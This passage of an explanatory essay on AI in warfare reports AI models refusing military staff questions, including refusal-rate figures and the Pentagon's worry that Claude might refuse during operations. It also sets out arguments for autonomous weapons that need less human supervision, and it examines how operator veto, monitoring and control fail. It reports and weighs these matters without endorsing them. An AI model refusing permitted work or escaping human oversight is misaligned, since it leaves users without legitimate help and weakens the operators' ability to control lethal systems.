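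Neither test measures how often a model would refuse an attack order, since nobody asked the models to attack anything. The veterans' questions were chosen to provoke refusals and the Virginia Tech questions to avoid them, so the refusal rate in ordinary staff work probably lies between the two results. A model that can recognise a test may also have learned to behave differently in one than it would on duty.

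The results are more useful as evidence that refusals are hard to predict. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the veterans' questions when it responded without reasoning first, and 83.3% when it reasoned first. A soldier who had learned which questions the model would answer in one setting could be badly wrong about the other.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, reached the American courts. It raised the question of whether an AI model might fail a commander. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the background, most of which is undisputed.

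American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

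Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's representatives on February 24, 2026. He gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept, and said he would otherwise designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

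On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He made the designation formal on March 3 under two statutes. Anthropic sued on March 9 in one court in California and another in Washington.

In a memorandum of March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that Claude could "drift", or degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and claimed that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions.

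Anthropic answered that it could not do what Michael feared. Once it has delivered a model for the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The model does not change by itself, and replacing it means training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government produced no evidence to the contrary and eventually conceded that Anthropic lacked such access. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in approving operations, or any say in them beyond its usage terms. On August 27 she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism.

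That settled the concern that the supplier might interfere with a model already in use, but a model can also refuse on its own. The appeals court in Washington considered this possibility on September 25, when it upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon was concerned that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations, and the court found this reasonable. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and also cited evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms.

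Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. He pointed to Anthropic's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude. The majority did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute requires malicious intent.

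The evidence of refusals was thinner than that ruling might suggest. Judge Lin's order describes a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency using the ordinary commercial Claude, and says that Anthropic worked promptly to resolve it. *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative news site PJ Media, adds that the appeal record describes refusals over threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic developed a separate version, Claude Gov, to handle more national security work. The Pentagon had some reason to worry, since the public Claude models refused between a third and nearly half of the veterans' questions in EdgeRunner's test. But the relevant measure is how often Claude Gov refuses military tasks, which the Pentagon was able to test.

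The two prohibitions were also separate from anything trained into the model. Judge Lin found that the usage terms for the Pentagon were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means. Claude would have answered the same questions with or without them, and they could not have stopped it in the middle of a mission.

The case was still open in November 2026. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to *Feds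 Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### The terms for other suppliers

Hegseth had already instructed officials on January 9, 2026, to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services, which would cover OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. At the February meeting, he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power".

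OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon around the time that Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon collapsed. In an internal memorandum that the news site The Information published, Amodei dismissed the agreement's "safety layer" as "safety theater". His judgment deserves somewhat less weight because he was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost its place. But the term "safety layer" suggests that OpenAI and the Pentagon had discussed technical safeguards as well as permitted uses.

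A supplier that allows every lawful use may still deliver a model that refuses more often than a competitor's. OpenAI's public GPT 5.2 refused 95.2% of the veterans' questions, compared with 33.5% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The versions these companies supply to the military may behave quite differently, and the military cannot learn how from contract clauses about permitted uses.

### The June 2026 memorandum

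On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum telling the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It directs the Department of Defense to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reports that the systems must also be reliable, robust, "steerable and controllable", and protected from unauthorised interference. The Department had 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons, and must now review it every year.

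A weapon can fail to "respect the chain of command" either by attacking without authority or by declining an authorised attack. Coming after the quarrel with Anthropic, the phrase reads naturally as a demand for obedience. But according to AP, the memorandum also acknowledges the need for oversight of autonomous weapons. AP also quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, as saying that people must have confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

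The memorandum deals more directly with vendors withdrawing service. Edwards reports that agencies must revise their purchasing within 120 days so that they can quickly bring in advanced models from several vendors. An agency with three suppliers can keep operating if one withdraws. Having several suppliers gives less protection against trained refusals, because a replacement model may decline the same request.

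### Should a lethal system ever refuse?

The first argument for a weapon that never refuses an order is that commanders are responsible for the force they use and could stand trial for it. If a machine overrides a commander, the decision is made by something that no court can punish.

This objection is stronger against refusals that come from a company's training than against refusals that the military has written itself. If a general forbids strikes within 200 metres of a hospital and loads that rule into a weapon's governor, then a weapon that refuses a lieutenant's order to strike the hospital gate is following the more senior order, and authority stays inside the chain of command. Nobody in that chain chose the refusals of a model trained for civilian use, although officials who test a model and then deploy it have arguably accepted its known limits, as they accept the limited range of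 a missile.

Supporters of obedience also argue that unpredictable refusals endanger troops. A platoon that crosses the road expecting the munition to hit an enemy vehicle may die if the munition keeps circling. Because the refusal rates of current language models vary so much with wording and settings, this is the best argument for keeping them away from the moment of attack. But it applies only to refusals that the platoon's commander can't predict. If he knows that the weapon will not strike near a hospital, he can plan around it. Complete obedience can also endanger troops, since a weapon that obeys every order will attack the platoon if somebody enters the platoon's own coordinates.

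When bad orders are rare, even an accurate refusal rule can block many more good attacks than bad ones. In a hypothetical example, an army sends 10,000 attack orders, of which 10 are serious mistakes. Its governor catches 90% of the mistakes and wrongly refuses 1% of the proper orders. It stops 9 bad attacks and about 100 good ones, so roughly 92% of its refusals are wrong. If the weapon reports each refusal at once and the operator can override it, the 100 good attacks may be delayed only briefly. If the refusals are silent, or the link is down, those attacks do not happen. An operator who finds that 11 refusals in 12 are wrong may start overriding all of them, including the 9 that were right.

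The remaining premise of the argument for obedience is that people should judge legality, and the tests support it. In the Virginia Tech study, the best models chose the correct rule about 95% of the time and the worst about 81%, on written questions that supplied all the facts. The models did worse when they had to weigh competing values or apply proportionality under uncertainty. In a real attack, they would also face poor images, deception and time pressure.

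Soldiers, however, must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, meaning orders that are obviously illegal. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, does not protect a subordinate who obeys such an order. In 1921 a German court convicted two submarine officers of taking part in an attack on the lifeboats of the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle*, although their commander had ordered it. If a machine that never refuses replaces the crew, a commander needs fewer people to go along with an order like that.

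The duty applies only imperfectly to a munition, which has a classifier and rules but cannot understand an order, fear punishment or feel revulsion as a soldier can. But the duty is narrow, so software can imitate it more easily than a general judgement of legality. To follow a rule against attacking lifeboats, the software must recognise lifeboats but need not weigh military advantage against civilian deaths. An enemy who learns of such a rule can exploit it, for instance by putting soldiers in lifeboats or painting red crosses on ammunition trucks.

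Designers then have to decide whether anyone may override the refusal. If a named commander can, and the system records the override, the rule will still catch many honest mistakes, and the commander can attack a truck that the system has wrongly classified as protected. But a commander who intends to kill the people in the lifeboats could also use the override. Without one, the weapon would refuse his order if it recognised the boats, but it would also refuse to attack any ammunition truck with a red cross on its roof.

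## The power to stop an attack in time

If a weapon carries out a bad order or picks a bad target by itself, the last safeguard is a person who stops it. An operator has the power to intervene in an attack if she has a way to prevent it, enough time to act, and permission to do so. Without all three, she can only watch. The test is whether an operator who sees a wrong attack begin and wants to stop it could change the result. With some weapons, the result would be the same as if she were absent.

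The *intervention window* is the time an operator has to stop an attack. It runs from the first sign of what the machine will do until nobody can stop it.

### What takes the power away

The most obvious reason an operator might be unable to stop an attack is a jammed link. In Ukraine, AI-guided drones increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Designers could preserve the operator's veto under jamming by making the weapon attack only while it receives a permission signal, perhaps once a second, and break off when the signal stops. But an enemy with a jammer could then stop every attack, so an army that expects jamming has good reason to prefer a weapon that carries on without the signal.

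A fast weapon leaves the operator less time to intervene, even when the communications link is perfect. If a gun fires half a second after it detects an incoming drone, the operator has no chance to veto that shot, though she can still switch the gun off before the next one.

One person may also have too many machines to watch. Suppose an operator supervises two munitions that will each start a dive at a random moment in the next ten minutes, with a 12-second window for each dive. The chance that the two windows overlap is about 4%. With ten munitions there are 45 pairs of windows, and the chance that at least one pair overlaps is about 86%. During an overlap, the operator would have to split her attention or let one dive go unexamined.

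People who check targets before an attack can be just as overloaded. Ukraine's Avengers software searches drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds around the clock, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Avengers does not fire weapons, and people validate its targets. Many people presumably share this work, but according to the article, exhausted analysts may still "rubber-stamp" recommendations they cannot properly re-examine.

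Some weapons have no abort function. Their designers may have left out the receiver to save money or to give the enemy nothing to jam. The lack of an abort function matters more when the machine, rather than a person, selects the target. Few people would say that gunners have no control over an artillery shell, even though they cannot recall it, because they chose where it would land.

An operator may also have a working abort button but no authority to press it, because her orders reserve that decision for an officer in another room. An engineer inspecting the weapon would not find this problem.

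### A 12-second window

In a hypothetical example, a loitering munition begins its dive 700 metres from a vehicle and flies at 50 metres a second. It would hit the vehicle after 14 seconds, but it needs the last two seconds to pull away, so the operator has 12 seconds to stop the attack.

| Stage | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The video of the dive reaches her screen | 3 | 3 |
| She notices that the munition is diving | 4 | 7 |
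| She decides that the attack is wrong and must stop | 5 | 12 |
| Her abort command reaches the munition | 1 | 13 |

The operator decides just as the window for stopping the attack closes, so her command arrives a second too late. If engineers cut the video delay to one second, the command would arrive with a second to spare. With the original delay, if she had to consult an officer for ten seconds before deciding, it would arrive 11 seconds too late.

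Operators spend only five of the 13 seconds on judgement. Telling them to decide faster is the easiest way to save time, but it shortens the one stage that needs a person.

The weapon's default determines what happens if the operator decides too late. A munition that attacks unless she vetoes it will carry out the wrong attack. One that waits for her approval will not attack, which is the right result here but would be a missed attack if the target were a proper one.

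### From seeing an error to stopping it

The time an operator takes varies, and so does the time available, so it is more useful to ask how often a supervisor would succeed. In a second invented example, she sees 95% of wrong attacks begin and recognises 70% of those as wrong. She decides in time in 60% of the cases she recognises, and 80% of the commands she then sends get through.

$$P(\text{stopped}) = 0.95 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \approx 0.32$$

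Each figure is conditional on success at the stage before, so the multiplication does not assume that the stages are independent.

Out of 1,000 wrong attacks, the operator would see 950, recognise 665 as wrong, decide in time on 399 and stop 319. Lost commands cause only 80 of the 681 failures. She fails to recognise 285 of the attacks she sees and decides too late on another 266. If every command got through, her chance of stopping a wrong attack would rise only from 0.32 to 0.40. If she also saw every attack, it would be 0.42. With the original link but unlimited time to decide, it would be 0.53.

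Different inputs would change the ranking. Under heavy jamming, for example, the chance that a command arrives could fall almost to zero. But the product can never be higher than its lowest factor, so a better radio helps little if the supervisor cannot tell a proper target from a bus. The calculation also leaves out mistaken aborts. An operator who aborts whenever she has a doubt will stop more wrong attacks, but also more proper ones. A military could measure all of this in exercises by planting wrong attacks among proper ones and recording the stage at which supervisors fail.

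### Ten drones and no video

In the Ukrainian test with ten autonomous drones, supervisors could not stop an attack after launch. "There is no connection to the drone at all," the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). He added that nobody could see the video. The crew had deliberately put the drones into a "Terminator mode" that searched for targets and attacked them, so people chose only the area and the moment of launch.

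There was no video, so nobody watched the attacks. People later flew piloted drones over the area and inferred from what was on the ground that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck". This inference is plausible, but the battlefield was full of artillery and other drones, so it does not establish which weapon killed whom, or whether the autonomous drones attacked anything else first.

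The test took place around the middle of 2024 near Chasiv Yar, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), and became public only on June 10, 2026. The only source is Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones and may benefit from a reputation for deadly ones. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed his account and officially prohibits using AI in the final stage of an attack. The article adds that such weapons may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations easier to deny.

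### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

There is more physical evidence for Russia's July 2026 strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, but much of it comes from other drones of the same type, the Molniya. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) sets out the findings of the New York Times investigation. Ukrainian officials and experts drew the inferences in the table, and the last column gives possible reasons for doubt.

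| What investigators reported | What they inferred | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The drones carried cameras but no antennas | No operator controlled them in flight | The wreckage in the newspaper's photographs came from two other drones |
| None of the group of about six drones was transmitting | The same | A drone that sends nothing could still receive commands, if it had an antenna |
| The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers | The computer chose the final target | The same computer could be there only for navigation |
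| The computer held terrain images and code for recognising types of target | The drone navigated by the images and looked for propane tanks | The code shows what the software could recognise, not what it recognised that day |

Together these findings make a good case that nobody was flying the drone when it exploded. The missing antenna matters most, because the other findings are also consistent with a drone that a person could redirect. Investigators could read the software because it was not encrypted, as Katola (2026) also reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. According to The Insider, Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, and experts had found these computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Newsbeast's Greek news report *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* says that some of the computers came from the debris at the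 petrol station.

The Insider writes that operators directed the drone towards a particular petrol station, while Meduza describes an operator who programs the drone to fly there. The two accounts are compatible if "directed" means that people loaded a destination before launch. If it means that someone steered the drone in flight, the drone must have had a link, which contradicts the evidence about antennas.

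The last chance to stop the attack probably came before take-off. Newsbeast cites Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who says that Russian systems of this kind are not fully autonomous at every stage. In this case, people chose the petrol station as the target. A working video link might have let an operator see that the drone would not clear a nearby building, but an operator who had accepted a petrol station in a city as a target might not have wanted to stop the attack to protect the people sheltering beside that building.

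### Does a supervisor amount to human control?

Defenders of supervised weapons often say that they remain under human control because a person can step in. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A weapon is under human control if a person can stop any attack that he or she judges to be wrong.
2. The supervisor can see each attack coming and understands it well enough to judge it.
3. The supervisor has enough time, a command that works and the authority to use it.
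4. A supervised weapon is therefore under human control.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise treats a veto as equal to a choice. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, rejects that view. He distinguishes five levels of human control in *Staying in the Loop* (2016).

| Sharkey's level | What the person does | Usual term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | In the loop |
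| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program supplies | In the loop |
| 3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | In the loop |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto an attack on a target that a program has selected | On the loop |
| 5 | Has no part in selecting the target or starting the attack | Out of the loop |

Sharkey considers level 1 the ideal. He objects to level 4 because a short veto period leaves no time for doubt or deliberation. He also distrusts level 3, since people tend to accept what a computer proposes. His scale separates three arrangements that are all called "in the loop". An officer who has studied a building for a week is in a different position from one who approves a target two seconds after it appears on a screen.

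A level 4 supervisor with ten minutes and good video seems to exercise more control than a level 1 planner who chose a target the day before from an old photograph, so the levels cannot replace a measurement of the intervention window. But Sharkey's objection still applies to windows of a few seconds, which are common in air defence.

The second and third premises are factual claims, which Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examined in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air defence systems. These systems have had automatic modes for decades, so they offer the longest record of people supervising weapons that can attack by themselves. Bode and Watts argue that a supervisor needs to understand how the system makes decisions, know what is happening around it, and be able to question its output. They find that automation has steadily eroded all three abilities. Operators now often play a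 minimal part in individual attacks, though they remain formally in charge. The failures discussed in the study include the Patriot shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003.

Bode and Watts chose cases that ended in disaster, so their study cannot show how often supervision fails. Armed forces do not publish the number of wrong engagements that supervisors stopped. The study does show that the second premise can be false even when a trained crew sits at a working console, so the argument fails as a general rule. Whether a supervised weapon is under human control depends on the particular weapon, crew and situation. Bode and Watts also worry that governments will treat the limited supervision of air defence as the accepted standard for other weapons.

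### The case for less supervision

Armed forces have serious reasons for wanting weapons that need less supervision. In air defence, the attacker determines how much time an operator has to respond. Suppose that 20 drones will arrive together in 30 seconds, and an operator needs five seconds to approve each interception. She can approve only six before the drones arrive, and the other 14 get through. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval for every interception during such an attack can lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths, than letting a supervised system fire by itself under rules that people set beforehand. Its example is Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that does not need approval for each target.

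Drone operators are also targets. An elite Russian unit called Rubicon has been attacking Ukrainian forces well behind the front since 2024, and one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. Ukrainian frontline units have only 50–60% of the soldiers they should have, according to The Cipher Brief. A commander who keeps a person on every link may be risking that person's life for a veto that jamming will disable anyway. And if his weapons need a link to attack, the enemy can protect every target within range of a jammer.

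Competition also puts pressure on human oversight. Semafor reports that British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, and that one of them told the Financial Times "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar argument about speed when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

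The argument from speed is convincing for defending a ship or base against missiles. Few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at several hundred metres a second, and a crew can set the rules in advance. The argument is much weaker for strikes on the ground, where civilians are often nearby and the attacker can usually choose when to begin. Waiting another minute before striking a parked truck may let it escape, but that is a much smaller loss than a ship and everyone aboard.

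Jamming is a stronger argument for unsupervised weapons, because it affects ground strikes too. An army that refuses to use such weapons for ground strikes will give up some attacks that would have succeeded. Competition is a weaker argument, since an adversary's willingness to use a weapon does not show that the weapon works well. Tom's Hardware reports that one academic concluded the test with ten drones must have shown that keeping humans in the loop is militarily better. That is a guess, since Ukraine could have had legal or political reasons for describing the mission as a one-off.

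Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, accepts that people perform poorly under this sort of pressure. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that governments should require meaningful human certification instead of meaningful human control. A military would have to show through rigorous testing that an autonomous weapon performs better than people do in similar circumstances.

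The invented figures from earlier show why this is attractive. Suppose a weapon makes 10 wrong attacks in every 1,000 and its supervisor stops 32% of them, so about seven still go ahead. The supervisor would have to stop 90% to match an unsupervised weapon that makes only one wrong attack in 1,000. Anyone who cares mainly about the number of victims should therefore want better weapons at least as much as better supervision.

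But certification shows only that a system met certain requirements under specified conditions at one point in time, as Homeland Security News Wire notes, and it means less if the weapon goes on learning. Even a weapon that never changes will meet situations its testers did not think of, and an enemy will look for them deliberately. A supervisor may be useful in those situations if she has time to intervene. Certification also needs independent testers, but the Pentagon's budget request for this year proposed cutting the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

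Cummings's proposal would work better if it also covered the supervisor. Testers could measure how many wrong attacks are carried out with and without a supervisor at the console. If the supervisor made no difference, the military could no longer count her as a safeguard.

### What the American rules require

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, requires that an operator be able to end an engagement only for weapons in the operator-supervised category. The general test is "appropriate" human judgement, and nobody has clearly defined "appropriate". An article in Small Wars Journal calls the word especially ambiguous under heavy jamming, and recommends a separate memorandum on when commanders may take people out of the loop.

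The 90-day deadline that President Trump's June memorandum set for updating the directive passed on September 3. The Department does not appear to have published a new version by late November. It may have revised the policy without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine.

The military approved that doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to fire at, in April 2026. Bloomberg reviewed a copy and made it public in the June story that NDTV carried. The doctrine foresees AI that starts actions while people monitor, and says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and says that the military needs unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tools they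 use.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This statement describes present practice, so it does not contradict a chapter about the future. It also does not bind anyone, because the directive permits weapons that select and strike targets by themselves once they have passed review.

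The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more specific requirements in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, weapons would have to let human operators supervise them and include methods for intervention or termination, as well as fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The people in control would have to receive adequate monitoring data. The military would record the data and logic behind target selection and keep a central record of failures and near misses. The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

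The records and the store of near misses could supply much of the evidence missing from the debate about air defence. The requirement for a method of termination would rule out a drone without a receiver, if the military applied it strictly. But as worded, an abort command that takes 13 seconds would count as a method of termination even if operators had only 12 seconds to stop the attack. It is also unclear how a weapon should comply once jamming has cut its link.

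Most of this text follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft. Other senators introduced rival bills. Kirsten Gillibrand's would also ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, whereas the committee would ban it only from decisions to launch or detonate them. The full Senate and the House of Representatives still need to agree to the draft. The draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, but only the Senate's version contains that section, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Pentagon has gone ahead with plans for its own command by October 2027, and the Army wants to speed up fielding of "autonomous fires" by the 2028 fiscal year.

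### The Geneva talks

International rules are further off. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed that the conference start negotiating a binding agreement.

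Most countries at the UN talks supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, and some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the participants settled on "develop". The mandate they adopted on November 21 places no new restriction on any weapon, but gives the experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty remained possible, according to Anews.

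The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN resolution the month before. The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and that restricts the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would not depend on an operator's reaction time, although states would have to agree on how predictable a weapon must be.

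The experts' text covers human control before and during the use of a weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that once jamming cuts a drone off from its operators, only what people did before launch can count as human control. The same is true of a drone without an antenna from the moment it takes off.

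## Automation complacency and automation bias

An operator with a good link, a working abort command and enough time can still let a wrong attack go ahead because she is looking at something else. The hypothetical supervisor who stopped 32% of wrong attacks was assumed to see 95% of them begin, which is optimistic for someone who has watched the same weapon behave properly for months.

*Automation complacency* means checking a machine less than its real failure rate warrants. *Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, rather than on other available evidence. An operator who glances at the video every five minutes while she fills in a log may be complacent. If she looks at the video, sees a tractor, and approves the attack because the machine labels it "missile launcher", she shows automation bias.

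Fatigue and loss of vigilance can produce the same missed attack, but they have different causes and call for different remedies.

| Condition | What goes wrong | When it appears | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | A tired person does worse at most tasks | After long work or too little sleep, with or without automation | Rest |
| Loss of vigilance | A watcher detects fewer rare signals as a dull watch goes on | With or without automation, even if watching is the only task | Shorter watches |
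| Complacency | An operator checks a machine too seldom | Mainly when other tasks compete for attention | Fewer competing tasks, experience of failures |
| Bias | An operator gives the machine's output too much weight | When the output conflicts with other evidence | Practice with wrong outputs |

Writers do not always distinguish automation complacency from automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), for example, uses "automation bias" for over-reliance in general, including reduced vigilance.

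### Errors of omission and commission

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction or warning from the aid, without checking it or despite evidence against it.

Suppose a munition's software is designed to warn the operator when a civilian vehicle comes near the target. If a bus pulls in without triggering a warning and she overlooks it, she makes an error of omission. Approving an attack on the bus after the software labels it a troop carrier would be an error of commission.

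If a weapon attacks unless someone vetoes it, an operator can make an error of commission without doing anything. For example, the screen shows a planned attack on a target wrongly labeled a "troop carrier", the operator accepts the label, and the munition attacks. The type of error depends on whether the machine gave no information or wrong information, not on whether the operator acted.

Researchers disagree about what to call these errors. Skitka counts both as automation bias, while Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to bias and missing advice to complacency. The definition of bias used here is closer to Skitka's because it includes errors made when the machine gives no warning. An operator who fails to notice the bus may be both complacent, because she seldom looked, and biased, because she took the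 lack of a warning as proof that the road was clear.

### How attention moves away

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments on both problems and explained them largely by attention. An operator with several jobs cannot attend to them all, so she turns from the one the machine handles well to those that need her. She checks the machine less often as time passes, because each uneventful hour seems to confirm that she was right to look away. She will check more if she notices a failure, but missed failures don't reduce her confidence.

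This account implies that complacency should appear when a person has other work to do and should be weak when she has none. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had already tested that. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

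The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes under automation, participants whose routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than the others did. When the researchers removed the steering and fuel tasks, participants detected failures very well, whatever the routine's reliability.

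People who only had to monitor did well, so tiredness alone cannot explain this pattern. Nor were participants simply trusting a good machine, because some of those with constant reliability had a routine that was consistently poor. People may find it easy to stop thinking about a routine whose reliability never changes. If a military gives a supervisor a second weapon or a pile of reports because the first weapon seldom needs her, she becomes more likely to miss the first weapon's failures.

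But the sessions lasted only half an hour. On an eight-hour watch, an operator with a single screen and nothing else to do would face ordinary loss of vigilance instead. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

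Bainbridge argued more broadly that designers automate a job because people do it badly, then ask a person to make sure the machine does it well. They also leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate, which is usually the hard part. If the operator has to take over, the problem will probably be an unusual one, and she will be less skilled than when she did the whole job herself because she has had less practice.

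Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris named the *out-of-the-loop problem* in 1995. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises it as the loss of both situation awareness and manual skill in a person who has left a task to automation. She may then struggle to take over after a breakdown. The "loop" here is the working knowledge that comes from doing a task, so an operator can be "in the loop" by military definitions and out of it in this sense. An operator with 12 seconds to stop a diving munition may spend all of them finding out where it is and what it is diving at.

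### What an aid gains and loses

Skitka measured how much people miss because of automation. Her experiment appears to be the one she published with Kathleen Mosier and M. D. Burdick in 1999. Eighty students worked through eight trials of a flight simulation, each a little over eight minutes long. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press buttons when their aircraft passed certain points on a map or when gauges went into the red. There were 100 such events in all.

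Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka told the students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. Everything was on the same screen, so checking took only a glance.

| Events | Number | Average correct without the aid | Average correct with the aid |
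|---|---|---|---|
| Aid announced them correctly | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | about 6 | 2.1 |
| All | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The "about 6" is the total minus the other averages. On the six silent events, students with the aid missed 41% and students without it missed 3%. Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy as 65%, but her averages imply 59%. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

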